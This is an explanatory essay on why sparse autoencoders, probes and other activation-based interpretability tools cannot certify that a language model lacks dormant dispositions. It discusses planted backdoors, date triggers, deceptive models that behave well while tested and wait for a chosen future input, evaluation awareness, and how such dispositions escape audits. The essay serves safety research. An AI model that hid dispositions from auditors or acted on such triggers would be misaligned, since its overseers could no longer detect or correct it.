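# Why activation-based interpretability cannot certify the absence of dormant dispositions

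## What is a dormant disposition, and what would it mean to certify that a model has none?

A *dormant disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under conditions that have not yet occurred. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a certain date appears in its input and insert security holes from then on. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Many of its tools work from samples. A researcher runs the network on a collection of texts, records the numbers that arise inside it, and looks for structure in them. This record doesn't include the inputs that would trigger a dormant disposition, because nobody has run the network on them. Whether the record can still rule the disposition out depends on what it contains and how strong a conclusion one wants to draw.

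### Inside a model that reads a sentence

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the sentence "We walked across the Golden Gate Bridge at sunset", it splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, so the list for "Bridge" takes in information from "Golden" and "Gate". An *activation* is a list that the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

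The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer updates the activations. Training sets them, and they stay the same afterwards whatever the input. Replacing the sentence with one about tax law would change only the activations. The weights already determine how the model would respond to a sentence nobody has typed yet, but the activations for that sentence do not exist until somebody types it.

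An activation with a thousand entries is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and much of interpretability rests on a hypothesis about how networks use that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a *feature*, meaning a property that the network represents, as a *direction* in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

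where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. At the token "Bridge" the sum might hold a large amount of a Golden Gate Bridge direction and a smaller amount of one for tourist attractions. The hypothesis has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it is not a law. In a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that its strong form, on which every concept has a direction of this sort, is false for some models.

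A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other. Networks can store more features than that by using directions that are almost at right angles, which is called *superposition*. This causes interference, since a feature that is strongly present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues showed when superposition is useful despite the interference, by training very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored extra features in directions that were not at right angles, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how far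 this carries over to large models.

Superposition makes the directions hard to find, because there are more of them than there are axes to look along. The most popular tool for the job is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with two layers. The first turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of coefficients $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. The second rebuilds the activation from those coefficients as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where the $d_i$ are a learned dictionary of directions and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

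$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the activations in the sample, so the objective favours directions that help reconstruct those activations.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One entry responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and would be active in the example sentence. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary were "dead", meaning that they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. These dead entries are mostly waste from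 the training procedure, so they should not be read as a list of the model's dormant dispositions. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number.

A *probe* is simpler and needs labelled examples. To test whether activations encode that a text mentions a bridge, a researcher records the activations on texts that mention one and texts that do not, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier amounts to a direction in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information, which the model may not use.

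### Fragile glasses

A glass on a shelf is fragile even while nobody drops it. The general puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. On the simplest analysis, an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For a language model, M is the behaviour and C is the *trigger*, the condition in the input that sets it off.

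A well-known problem for the analysis is that it implies a glass wrapped in foam is not fragile, since the glass would not break if struck. Yet the glass seems as fragile as ever. Some philosophers accept the implication and hold that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without the foam. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous outputs can make a system pass every test while the underlying model keeps its tendency to produce them, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the filter.

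The philosopher David Lewis amended the analysis to require an intrinsic property that, together with the condition, would cause the behaviour. For the glass, this is a feature of its molecular structure, which is present even when nothing strikes it. In a network, the corresponding property is in the weights. An activation is more like the stress in the glass at the moment of impact.

### Rare, or waiting?

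A test can miss a behaviour because the model happens not to produce it in response to a given prompt, or because the test leaves out the prompts that elicit it. The first can happen because language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) separates this randomness from the randomness in which prompts people send. Some behaviours are rare only because of sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries that had to be repeated 10,000 times or more before the model gave a harmful answer.

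Suppose hypothetical model A gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the prompt, while model B gives one every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Their failure rates are the same over a large mixed batch of prompts. But a million attempts at a single ordinary prompt would produce about a hundred harmful answers from model A and none from model B. Anyone who knows model B's trigger can make it fail at will, and its failure rate can jump if the mix of prompts changes. Only model B has a dormant disposition in the sense that matters here, at least until its trigger appears. Real models can combine both kinds of failure.

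A *backdoor* is a deliberately planted disposition, typically created by training the model on examples that pair a chosen trigger with a chosen behaviour. Planted dispositions are convenient for research because whoever planted them knows the right answer and can score the tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors with a tool that translates activations into plain words identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it. This shows that the tool can help auditors find concealed motives, but it is less relevant to dormant ones, because a model that puts chocolate into every recipe shows its habit on ordinary requests.

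Other dispositions arise unintentionally in training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs in the activations that the model had taken spurious cues to mean that the user's first language was not English. They then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Nobody had chosen this trigger, so nobody knew to test for it. The investigation started from transcripts in which the model had already misbehaved, and no such transcripts exist for an unplanned disposition that has never shown itself.

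The most concerning case is a *deceptive model*, which behaves well when it believes it is being tested so that it can pursue other aims later. Its trigger is its own judgement that the test is over, which is hard for a tester to induce. Sharkey and colleagues warn of training methods that give models an incentive to feign properties in order to pass an evaluation. A deceptive model would need to recognise when it is being tested, and there is evidence that models do pick up on this. Using a tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of such awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of conversations with real users. The tool's translations can be wrong, and noticing a test is not in itself deception.

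### Three things a clean audit might mean

Suppose a team has examined a model for some catastrophic behaviour and reports good news. The report could amount to any of three claims.

The weakest claim is a *null result* ("we found nothing"). It describes a search, and its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there had been something to find. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for the word "soluble" that applied only to things somebody had put into water, so it didn't settle whether a sugar lump that had stayed dry was soluble. Similarly, a null result establishes nothing about inputs outside the search unless some further argument connects them to the inputs inside it.

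A *probability bound* is stronger: "the probability of the behaviour is below $p$ on distribution $D$". Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formal version. Let $M$ be the model, and let $C$ be a test that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour. The quantity to bound is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big],$$

the chance that an input drawn from $D$ produces the behaviour. Sampling alone can deliver such a bound. If $n$ independent samples contain no failure, then by a standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, the failure probability is at most $1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$ with confidence $1 - \alpha$. For 10,000 clean samples and 95% confidence this comes to about 1 in 2,700. Getting down to one in a billion takes some 3.7 billion clean samples. Below roughly $1/n$ the samples say next to nothing: as Wu and Hilton note,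 a count of zero cannot tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

The strongest claim is a *universal guarantee* that no input in class $X$ produces the behaviour. Such proofs exist for some networks. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) explains that a program called a certifier can prove that no change within a permitted set of small changes to an input fools the network. Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete, which in practice makes it far too slow for large cases. Certifiers therefore use methods whose passes can be trusted, though their failures may be false alarms. The class $X$ is also usually just the neighbourhood of a single input, which is vastly smaller than the set of all prompts a user could type.

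Researchers use the word *certify* for both of the stronger claims, which seems right as long as the claim specifies the class, or the distribution and the bound. A null result should not be called a certification. Even a probability bound certifies less than it may appear to. If a trigger appears once in $10^{15}$ inputs from $D$, a bound of one in a billion on $D$ is correct, but the model still has the disposition. The bound certifies low risk only while real inputs resemble $D$.

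That is enough for most faults, such as a chatbot's occasional spelling mistakes. Catastrophic behaviour is different, partly because of scale. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that very large numbers of uses can turn a tiny probability into an eventual certainty, and that in some applications even a single failure is unacceptable. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) considers a system that handles ten requests a second and arrives at a required bound of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so a failure chance of $10^{-9}$ per request would mean roughly one failure every three years, which is still too many if the failure is a catastrophe. The other reason is that $D$ changes. Wu and Hilton point to attackers who search for inputs that were rare in testing, and a deceptive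 model would itself select some of those inputs to misbehave on.

Certifying is also more than *monitoring*, which means watching activations while the model is in use and raising an alarm if they look suspicious. A monitor can be useful without guaranteeing anything about inputs the model has not yet received.

### Which methods count as activation-based

SAEs, probes, principal component analysis and *crosscoders* are all activation-based methods. Principal component analysis, an older technique, finds the directions along which sampled activations vary most. Crosscoders, introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), are relatives of the SAE that read and reconstruct the activations of several layers or several models at once, so they can be used to compare a model before and after further training.

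The newest methods in this family are language models that describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents models that take an activation as input and answer questions about it. When tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two models, one that turns an activation into a description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over activations from a corpus of text.

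None of these methods analyses the weights of the model under study. The weights affect the results indirectly, since they produce the activations and the describing models begin as copies of the model they describe. But no step works out from the weights what the model would do with an input outside the sample. Sharkey and colleagues make the related complaint that dictionaries of directions describe what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. The methods also don't need the model's training data. They work from the sample, plus labels in the case of probes, and the choice of sample affects the results. SAEs trained on activations from general pretraining text tend to lack a good entry for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

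## Why can a method that learns from sampled activations miss something?

Suppose two models compute exactly the same activations on every input in a sample, but only one of them has a certain dormant disposition. A method that uses only those activations gives the same result for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

Let $A_M(S)$ be the record of activations that model $M$ produces on the sample $S$, and let $V$ be the method. If $A_M(S) = A_{M'}(S)$, then $V(A_M(S)) = V(A_{M'}(S))$ for any $V$. A larger dictionary or a better algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the two models. A probe's labels don't help either, because they describe sampled inputs and outputs that the two models share.

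Letting the method choose at random or abstain doesn't help much either. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, consider an auditor who must approve an update to an AI agent, block it or abstain, and whose evidence is the same whether the update is safe or harmful. Because the evidence is the same, the auditor approves with the same probability $p$ in both cases, blocks with the same probability $q$ and abstains with the same probability $r$. The chance of approving a harmful update is then $p$, and the chance of blocking a safe one is $q$. Since $p + q = 1 - r$, at least one of these is $(1-r)/2$ or more. An auditor who abstains 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time on at least one of the two kinds of update. Behera and Payal present this as an application of a standard argument in statistics. They also ran nine auditing rules on 272 matched pairs of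 safe and harmful updates. Because the evidence was the same within each pair, each rule made the same decisions on both updates.

A method that never certifies a model with the disposition also cannot certify a clean model that produces the same sampled activations.

A clean result can still raise the probability that a model is clean. Suppose that before an audit, someone assigns a 90% chance that the model is clean, a 5% chance that it has the disposition in a form the audit would detect, and a 5% chance that it has the disposition in a form that leaves the record unchanged. A clean result rules out the detectable form and raises the chance that the model is clean to about 94.7%. But the odds between the clean model and the undetectable one stay at 18 to 1, even if the audit is repeated on the same sample.

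*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a related result from the general principle that if an observer perceives two things as the same, anything it computes from those perceptions must also be the same. If a probe gives different readings on two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but if the readings match, the representations may still differ. A probe can therefore certify that a distinction is present, but it can certify that one is absent only if it discards no information from the representation it reads. Mahran's result concerns what a probe discards from the activations it receives. Sampling also leaves out every activation for inputs outside the sample.

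### A unit that never switches on

The proof would be idle if no such pair of models existed, but it is easy to build one. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Its hidden layer has three units. Two of them copy the inputs, and the third computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output is $x_1 + x_2 + w h$. In one model the outgoing weight $w$ is 10, and in its twin it is 0. The sample contains plenty of inputs, but never one in which both entries are 1.

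| Input | In the sample? | Before ReLU | Hidden unit $h$ | Output if $w = 10$ | Output if $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | yes | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 |

On the trigger, (1, 1), the outputs differ by 5. On everything else the two models agree at every layer.

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance. If the three sampled inputs are equally common, the variance of the hidden activations is 1/3 along the direction that contrasts $x_1$ with $x_2$, 1/9 along the direction that adds them, and 0 along $h$. The analysis therefore ranks $h$ last, as if it carried no information.

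An SAE has the same limitation. Its training loss penalises errors in reconstructing the sampled activations, which all have a zero in the third position. A dictionary entry pointing along $h$ would add error whenever it was active and would not affect the loss otherwise, so training does not favour learning it.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show more exactly how frequency enters. They analyse the case in which nearly all features are absent nearly all of the time, and find that the reconstruction loss is then approximately proportional to

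$$\sum_d M_d\,\lVert w_d - \hat{w}_d \rVert^2,$$

where $w_d$ is the true direction of feature $d$ and $\hat{w}_d$ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild it. The weight $M_d$ is the probability that the feature occurs on its own, multiplied by its average squared strength when it is present. If a feature never occurs in the sample, its $M_d$ is zero. The SAE could rebuild that feature perfectly or not at all without changing the loss.

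Training the probe adjusts each coefficient in proportion to the activation it multiplies. For $h$ that activation is zero in every sampled example, so the coefficient keeps its initial value. If the label is "the model gives a bad output", every sampled example is labeled "no", and the probe has no "yes" examples to learn from.

An auditor might reasonably become suspicious of a unit that stays at zero throughout the sample, but both twins have such a unit and only one of them is dangerous. Adding (1, 1) to the sample would not entirely settle the matter, because $h = 0.5$ in both models. A method that reads only the hidden layer would also have to look at the output to discover that the unit affects it in only one of them.

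Training changes a unit's outgoing weight only when the unit is active, apart from any general pressure to keep weights small. So if (1, 1) had been missing from the training data too, a learned weight of 10 would be hard to explain. The worry is that the trigger occurred in training but not in the auditor's sample. Somebody planting a backdoor can arrange this on purpose. It can also happen by accident, since the sample for an SAE is usually much smaller than the model's training data. A large network may also generalise a response it learned from some inputs to others that were in neither the training data nor the sample.

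### Silent without being idle

In the toy example, the dangerous direction coincides with a single unit that has no other function. In a large model, however, superposition makes practically any direction overlap with the directions of other features, so an auditor who searched for a direction with zero activity would not find one.

A *silent direction* is one along which no sampled activation is strong enough to affect what later layers compute. For example, suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot a - \theta)$ from the activation $a$, where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\theta$ is a threshold. The projection $d \cdot a$ measures how far the activation extends along $d$. If no sampled activation has a projection above $\theta$, the unit outputs zero throughout the sample.

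This is compatible with superposition. Tang and colleagues formalise near-orthogonality by requiring that the overlap between any two feature directions be at most some small $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and at most eight ordinary features are present at once, each with a strength of at most 1. Together they can raise the projection onto $d$ to at most 0.4, so the later unit, with a threshold of 0.5, never switches on. If the trigger then adds 1 along $d$, the projection is at least 0.6 even when all eight features reduce it, so the unit always switches on.

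Here the principal components show plenty of variance along $d$, all of it coming from other features. An SAE with good entries for those features rebuilds every sampled activation, including its small projection onto $d$, and an extra entry for $d$ itself would not improve the result. Cutting the later unit's outgoing connections again produces a twin whose sampled activations are identical at every layer. The proof carries over unchanged, but the visible clue of a unit stuck at zero in the layer under study has gone. (The later unit is still idle in this simple version. If it too shares its work with other features, then the twin must differ in something subtler than a cut connection, and constructing one takes more care.)

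*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines something close to a silent direction. The authors study activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input while overwriting part of its activation with the value from another input. They call a set of directions *dormant* on a distribution if overwriting it with values that occur on that distribution almost never changes the output much, although some other value would. In their toy network, the input $x$ becomes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The second entry is always 0, but setting it to 1 raises the output by 2.

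However, no input can change that second entry, so this network has a dormant direction but no dormant disposition. A direction is dangerous only if some input can move the model's activations along it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about patching experiments, and treats an effect that comes from activating a dormant pathway as one the network does not itself produce.

Still, Makelov and colleagues found the phenomenon in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something to somebody, so that the right next word is "Mary". One layer seemed to play almost no part in the choice, since overwriting its whole activation with that from a sentence with the names in the opposite order did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Yet overwriting a single direction within that layer cut the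 preference by 47% on average. The direction combined a component that varies between sentences without affecting the output and a component that hardly varies but can affect it. Overwriting the direction used the variation in the first component to move the activation along the second. The match with the definition is imperfect, because overwriting the second component alone cut the preference by 13.5%. But the experiment suggests that real networks contain directions that ordinary inputs barely use and that would change the output if the activation moved along them. It does not show whether any input would cause that movement.

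### Never, seldom, or never alone

A feature can be missing from an SAE's dictionary for several reasons, and the proof covers only the first of them.

If the feature is never active on the sample, the proof applies in full, and more data will help only if it includes the trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes this point about SAEs in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). ARC observes that if catastrophic inputs are rare, an SAE's training data is unlikely to contain any, so the SAE may not learn the features needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. ARC adds that even billions of samples may not include a single such input.

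Sharkey and colleagues also list an overly narrow training distribution among the possible reasons why an SAE lacks a concept that researchers want. They consider this dependence on the dataset a defect because the method was supposed to find a network's fundamental units of computation. The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* accepts that an SAE will not find a feature if the concept is missing from its training set, and calls this "fine". Its author worries more about the reverse error, in which an SAE finds a pattern that is common in the dataset but that the model doesn't use. Accepting missed features is reasonable when the goal is to understand how a model usually works, but much less so when the goal is to certify that the model is safe.

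A feature may instead be active on the sample, but too rarely to get a dictionary entry. The sample then does contain evidence of the feature, and a better method could in principle find it. The method misses it because it averages over the sample. Under the weighting that Tang and colleagues derive, a feature present once in a billion tokens counts a millionth as much as an equally strong feature present once in a thousand. When the dictionary has a limited number of entries, they go to the common features, which is one reason real dictionaries have gaps.

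ARC notes that this problem would remain even if an SAE's loss were calculated over the entire distribution, including catastrophic inputs. A "lethality" feature might be a good indicator of catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical activations, so it would hardly affect the average loss. The SAE's objective includes only a catastrophe's contribution to reconstruction error, which is unrelated to how important the catastrophe is.

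Finally, a feature may be active often but always together with another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Merging them lowers the ordinary SAE objective. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 and are always present with strength 1. Two separate dictionary entries reconstruct $u + v$ perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry along $u + v$ also reconstructs it perfectly, but the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ because $u + v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$.

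The merged entry causes problems only when one feature occurs without the other. If the trigger for some behaviour is $u$ without $v$, the sample contains thousands of examples of each feature but none of the trigger. "This statement is true" and "a human would believe this statement" could be such a pair. If all the data came from situations in which people believe only true things, a researcher could not separate the two even with ten times as much of it.

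### What zero occurrences in ten billion tokens would mean

Never having seen an event does put a ceiling on how common it can be. If an event has probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of $n$ draws without it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3,$$

and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, $p \approx 3/n$. Any rate much higher than that would probably have produced at least one occurrence. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives a slightly lower ceiling than the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, because it spends the whole 5% on the possibility that the true rate is too high.

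Suppose an auditor examines 10 billion tokens and finds no sign of a particular trigger. If we treat tokens as independent, the trigger's rate is at most about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per token with 95% confidence. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the volume of use, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts failure rates into expected incidents the same way. If the model goes on to process 10 trillion tokens, this bound allows up to about 3,000 expected events.

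The figure of 3,000 is a ceiling, and the true number may well be zero. Documents would be a better unit to count than tokens, because the tokens within a document are far from independent, but the ceiling would stay about the same. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the sample shrinks to 10 million units and the later use to 10 billion, which again gives a ceiling of about 3,000. The ceiling is always three times the ratio of later use to sample size. To bring it below one expected event, the auditor would have to examine a sample more than three times as large as everything the model will ever process.

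ARC draws a similar conclusion about deception. Even a system that could not tell training from deployment could act catastrophically with a small constant probability. Because it would typically spend more time deployed than in training, that probability could be low enough for it to get through training without incident but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

Extrapolation can sometimes forecast behaviour on many more queries than were tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries. Their method needs some small probabilities to extrapolate from. If a model never shows the behaviour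 on any tested query and always shows it on the trigger, there is no trend to extrapolate.

The rule of three also covers only one event at a time, or one class of events that the auditor can recognise. It doesn't bound the combined probability of many different events that are each too rare to have occurred. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies this combined probability for failures of AI systems, defined as the probability that the next test reveals a kind of failure that no earlier test has revealed. If 1,000 tests each turn up a different failure, test 1,001 will almost certainly reveal another, even though each remaining kind may be extremely rare. The paper provides an upper bound on this probability that holds no matter when the tester stops, and the bound falls as new kinds of failure stop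 appearing.

The same reasoning applies to features, provided we can tell when a feature is new. If new features are still appearing at the end of a long sample, then the unseen ones are common as a group, even if each is rare. A dictionary trained on that sample would be a poor basis for claiming that the model contains nothing else.

All of these calculations assume that the model's later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, or from one that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues' extension to testing on a different set of tasks also requires knowing how the distributions differ. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as it was in the sample, the ceiling on the rate rises from $3/n$ to at most $3K/n$. But if an input that had no chance of appearing in the sample could appear in use, no finite $K$ exists and this bound no longer applies.

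If the trigger is a date, a collection of texts from before that date may contain 10 billion tokens and no trigger. When the day arrives, the trigger may appear in every conversation that includes the current date, so the risk doesn't depend on how many clean tokens were sampled. ARC describes a more troubling possibility, in which a deceptive system can identify in advance a particular future input that would be a good opportunity for catastrophic action. It might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will eventually solve. Testers might guess the exact trigger and still be unable to produce it. Adding random inputs to the sample doesn't help much either. They include every possible trigger in principle, but ARC points out that the catastrophic inputs among them may be highly unrealistic and may make up only a small fraction of the inputs likely to occur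 in practice.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on four premises. Each of the main replies to it denies one of them.

1. *The direction really is silent.* ReLU blocks everything below the threshold, but many language models use smoother functions that let a little through. With one common choice, GELU, the toy's hidden unit would give about −0.15 on the sampled inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where ReLU gives 0, and an outgoing weight of 10 would turn this into a change of about −1.5 in the output. The twins would then differ on ordinary inputs. The leak shrinks quickly with distance from the threshold, though. At five units below it, GELU lets through only about a millionth.

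2. *The auditor knows nothing else about the geometry.* The proof treats a silent direction as one that could be anywhere. If networks arrange their features in regular patterns, the directions that an auditor has already found might indicate where another one must be, much as gaps in the periodic table once pointed to undiscovered elements.

3. *The method does not consult the weights.* In the toy network, reading a single number settles the matter, because it is 10 in one twin and 0 in the other. The online post about SAE features asks for something similar in real models, namely features that one could recognise from the weights without the full dataset. In a large model, however, the relevant information is spread over a vast number of weights, and nobody knows in advance which of them to read.

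4. *Nobody runs the model off the sample.* The toy network has only four possible inputs, so testing the fourth is trivial. An auditor could also set the hidden unit to 0.5 by hand and watch the output jump by 5 in one twin and stay put in the other. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, argue that audits of real models must include interventions of this sort, after a fixed probe on ordinary activations gave deliberately altered models the same verdict as the originals.

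## Can one list every feature of a model and check each?

Enumerative safety is the plan to list all of a model's features and show that none takes part in forbidden behaviour. The plan is appealing because safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", an example from *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). Olah observes that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a "never" claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training.

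Nobody can check such a claim one input at a time, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{470}$ different prompts of just 100 tokens. The number of features may be huge, but it is much smaller than that. If everything the model computes is some combination of its features, checking every feature would cover all the prompts at once.

### Trading inputs for features

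Elhage and colleagues set out this plan in 2022, in their paper's section on the strategic importance of superposition. They wanted a "universal quantifier", the "for all" of logic, over the basic units of a network's computation. Unlike a probe, a complete list of features would let researchers make statements about all of them, including ones they had never thought to look for, so the paper presents it as a tool against "unknown unknowns".

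In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can summarise *Othello* or recognise a phishing email, for example, needs some representation of deceit. So instead of claiming that a model has no feature for deception, they suggest the subtler claim that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. A *circuit* is a group of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out part of the model's computation. Templeton and colleagues later found features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet. They didn't think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and they expected that a satisfactory analysis would involve the circuits.

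Superposition is the main obstacle to making the list. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. If the features instead lay along other directions at right angles to each other, researchers could find one, remove it from the activations and look for the next. This fails under superposition, where a model has more features than dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, removing 1,000 independent directions leaves nothing, even if the model has 10,000 features.

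Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. They could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but they expected that doing the same in a large model would greatly reduce its performance. Superposition is most useful for storing rare features, and language models store many of them. For example, the paper notes that models have information about several of its own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Work on SAEs takes the second approach. By the paper's demanding standard for success, an account of a model must hold for the full distribution of inputs and for inputs outside it.

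The name "enumerative safety" seems to have come later. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use it for an "ambitious dream", which they credit to Elhage and colleagues, of a complete list of features that guarantees a model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a summary of a workshop on policy and technology, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) say that the approach "came to be known as" enumerative safety. In their version, one feature with unknown behaviour may be enough to count the model as unsafe. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said there was a significant chance it would not work.

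### What the plan has to assume

The plan needs three premises.

1. *Completeness.* The list contains every feature that the model can compute on any input.
2. *Understanding.* Researchers know what each listed feature responds to and what it affects, again on any input.
3. *Involvement.* The model cannot carry out the harmful behaviour unless listed features take part in a way that researchers would recognise.

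The argument from silent directions is an objection to the claim that the list is complete. Let $F$ be the set of features the model can compute on some input, and let $F_S$ be the set of those active somewhere in the sample $S$. Researchers can measure how well a dictionary covers $F_S$, but checking every feature requires a dictionary that covers $F$. A dormant disposition could depend on a feature in $F$ but not in $F_S$.

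One common measurement replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The reconstructions were therefore missing information that the model uses even on ordinary text. An SAE that left perplexity at 25 would not show that the list of features is complete either, because the twin networks described earlier, one dangerous and one clean, have identical activations on the sample, so the same SAE would get the same perfect score on both.

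Even if an SAE reconstructs a trigger's activation well, the trigger's feature may still be missing from the list. Large dictionaries have far more entries than the activation space has dimensions, so an SAE can often approximate a new direction by mixing unrelated entries.

### Gaps in real dictionaries

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their feature dictionaries were by checking whether they had features for things Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. The model could list all the boroughs of London and tens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

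The chance that a concept had its own entry depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training data. The chance was about 50% when the concept's frequency was close to one divided by the number of live entries. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries were live, so that frequency was about one in 12 million. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live entries. If the same relation held for a trigger that occurs once in $10^{15}$ tokens, the dictionary would need roughly $10^{15}$ live entries, about 30 million times the total number in their largest dictionary.

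These gaps are due to rarity, and a larger dictionary trained on more data should fill them. The test could not have found a silent feature, because it started from knowledge that the researchers could get the model to display. They knew that London has boroughs and could ask about them, but nobody can draw up a similar checklist for dispositions that no one has thought of.

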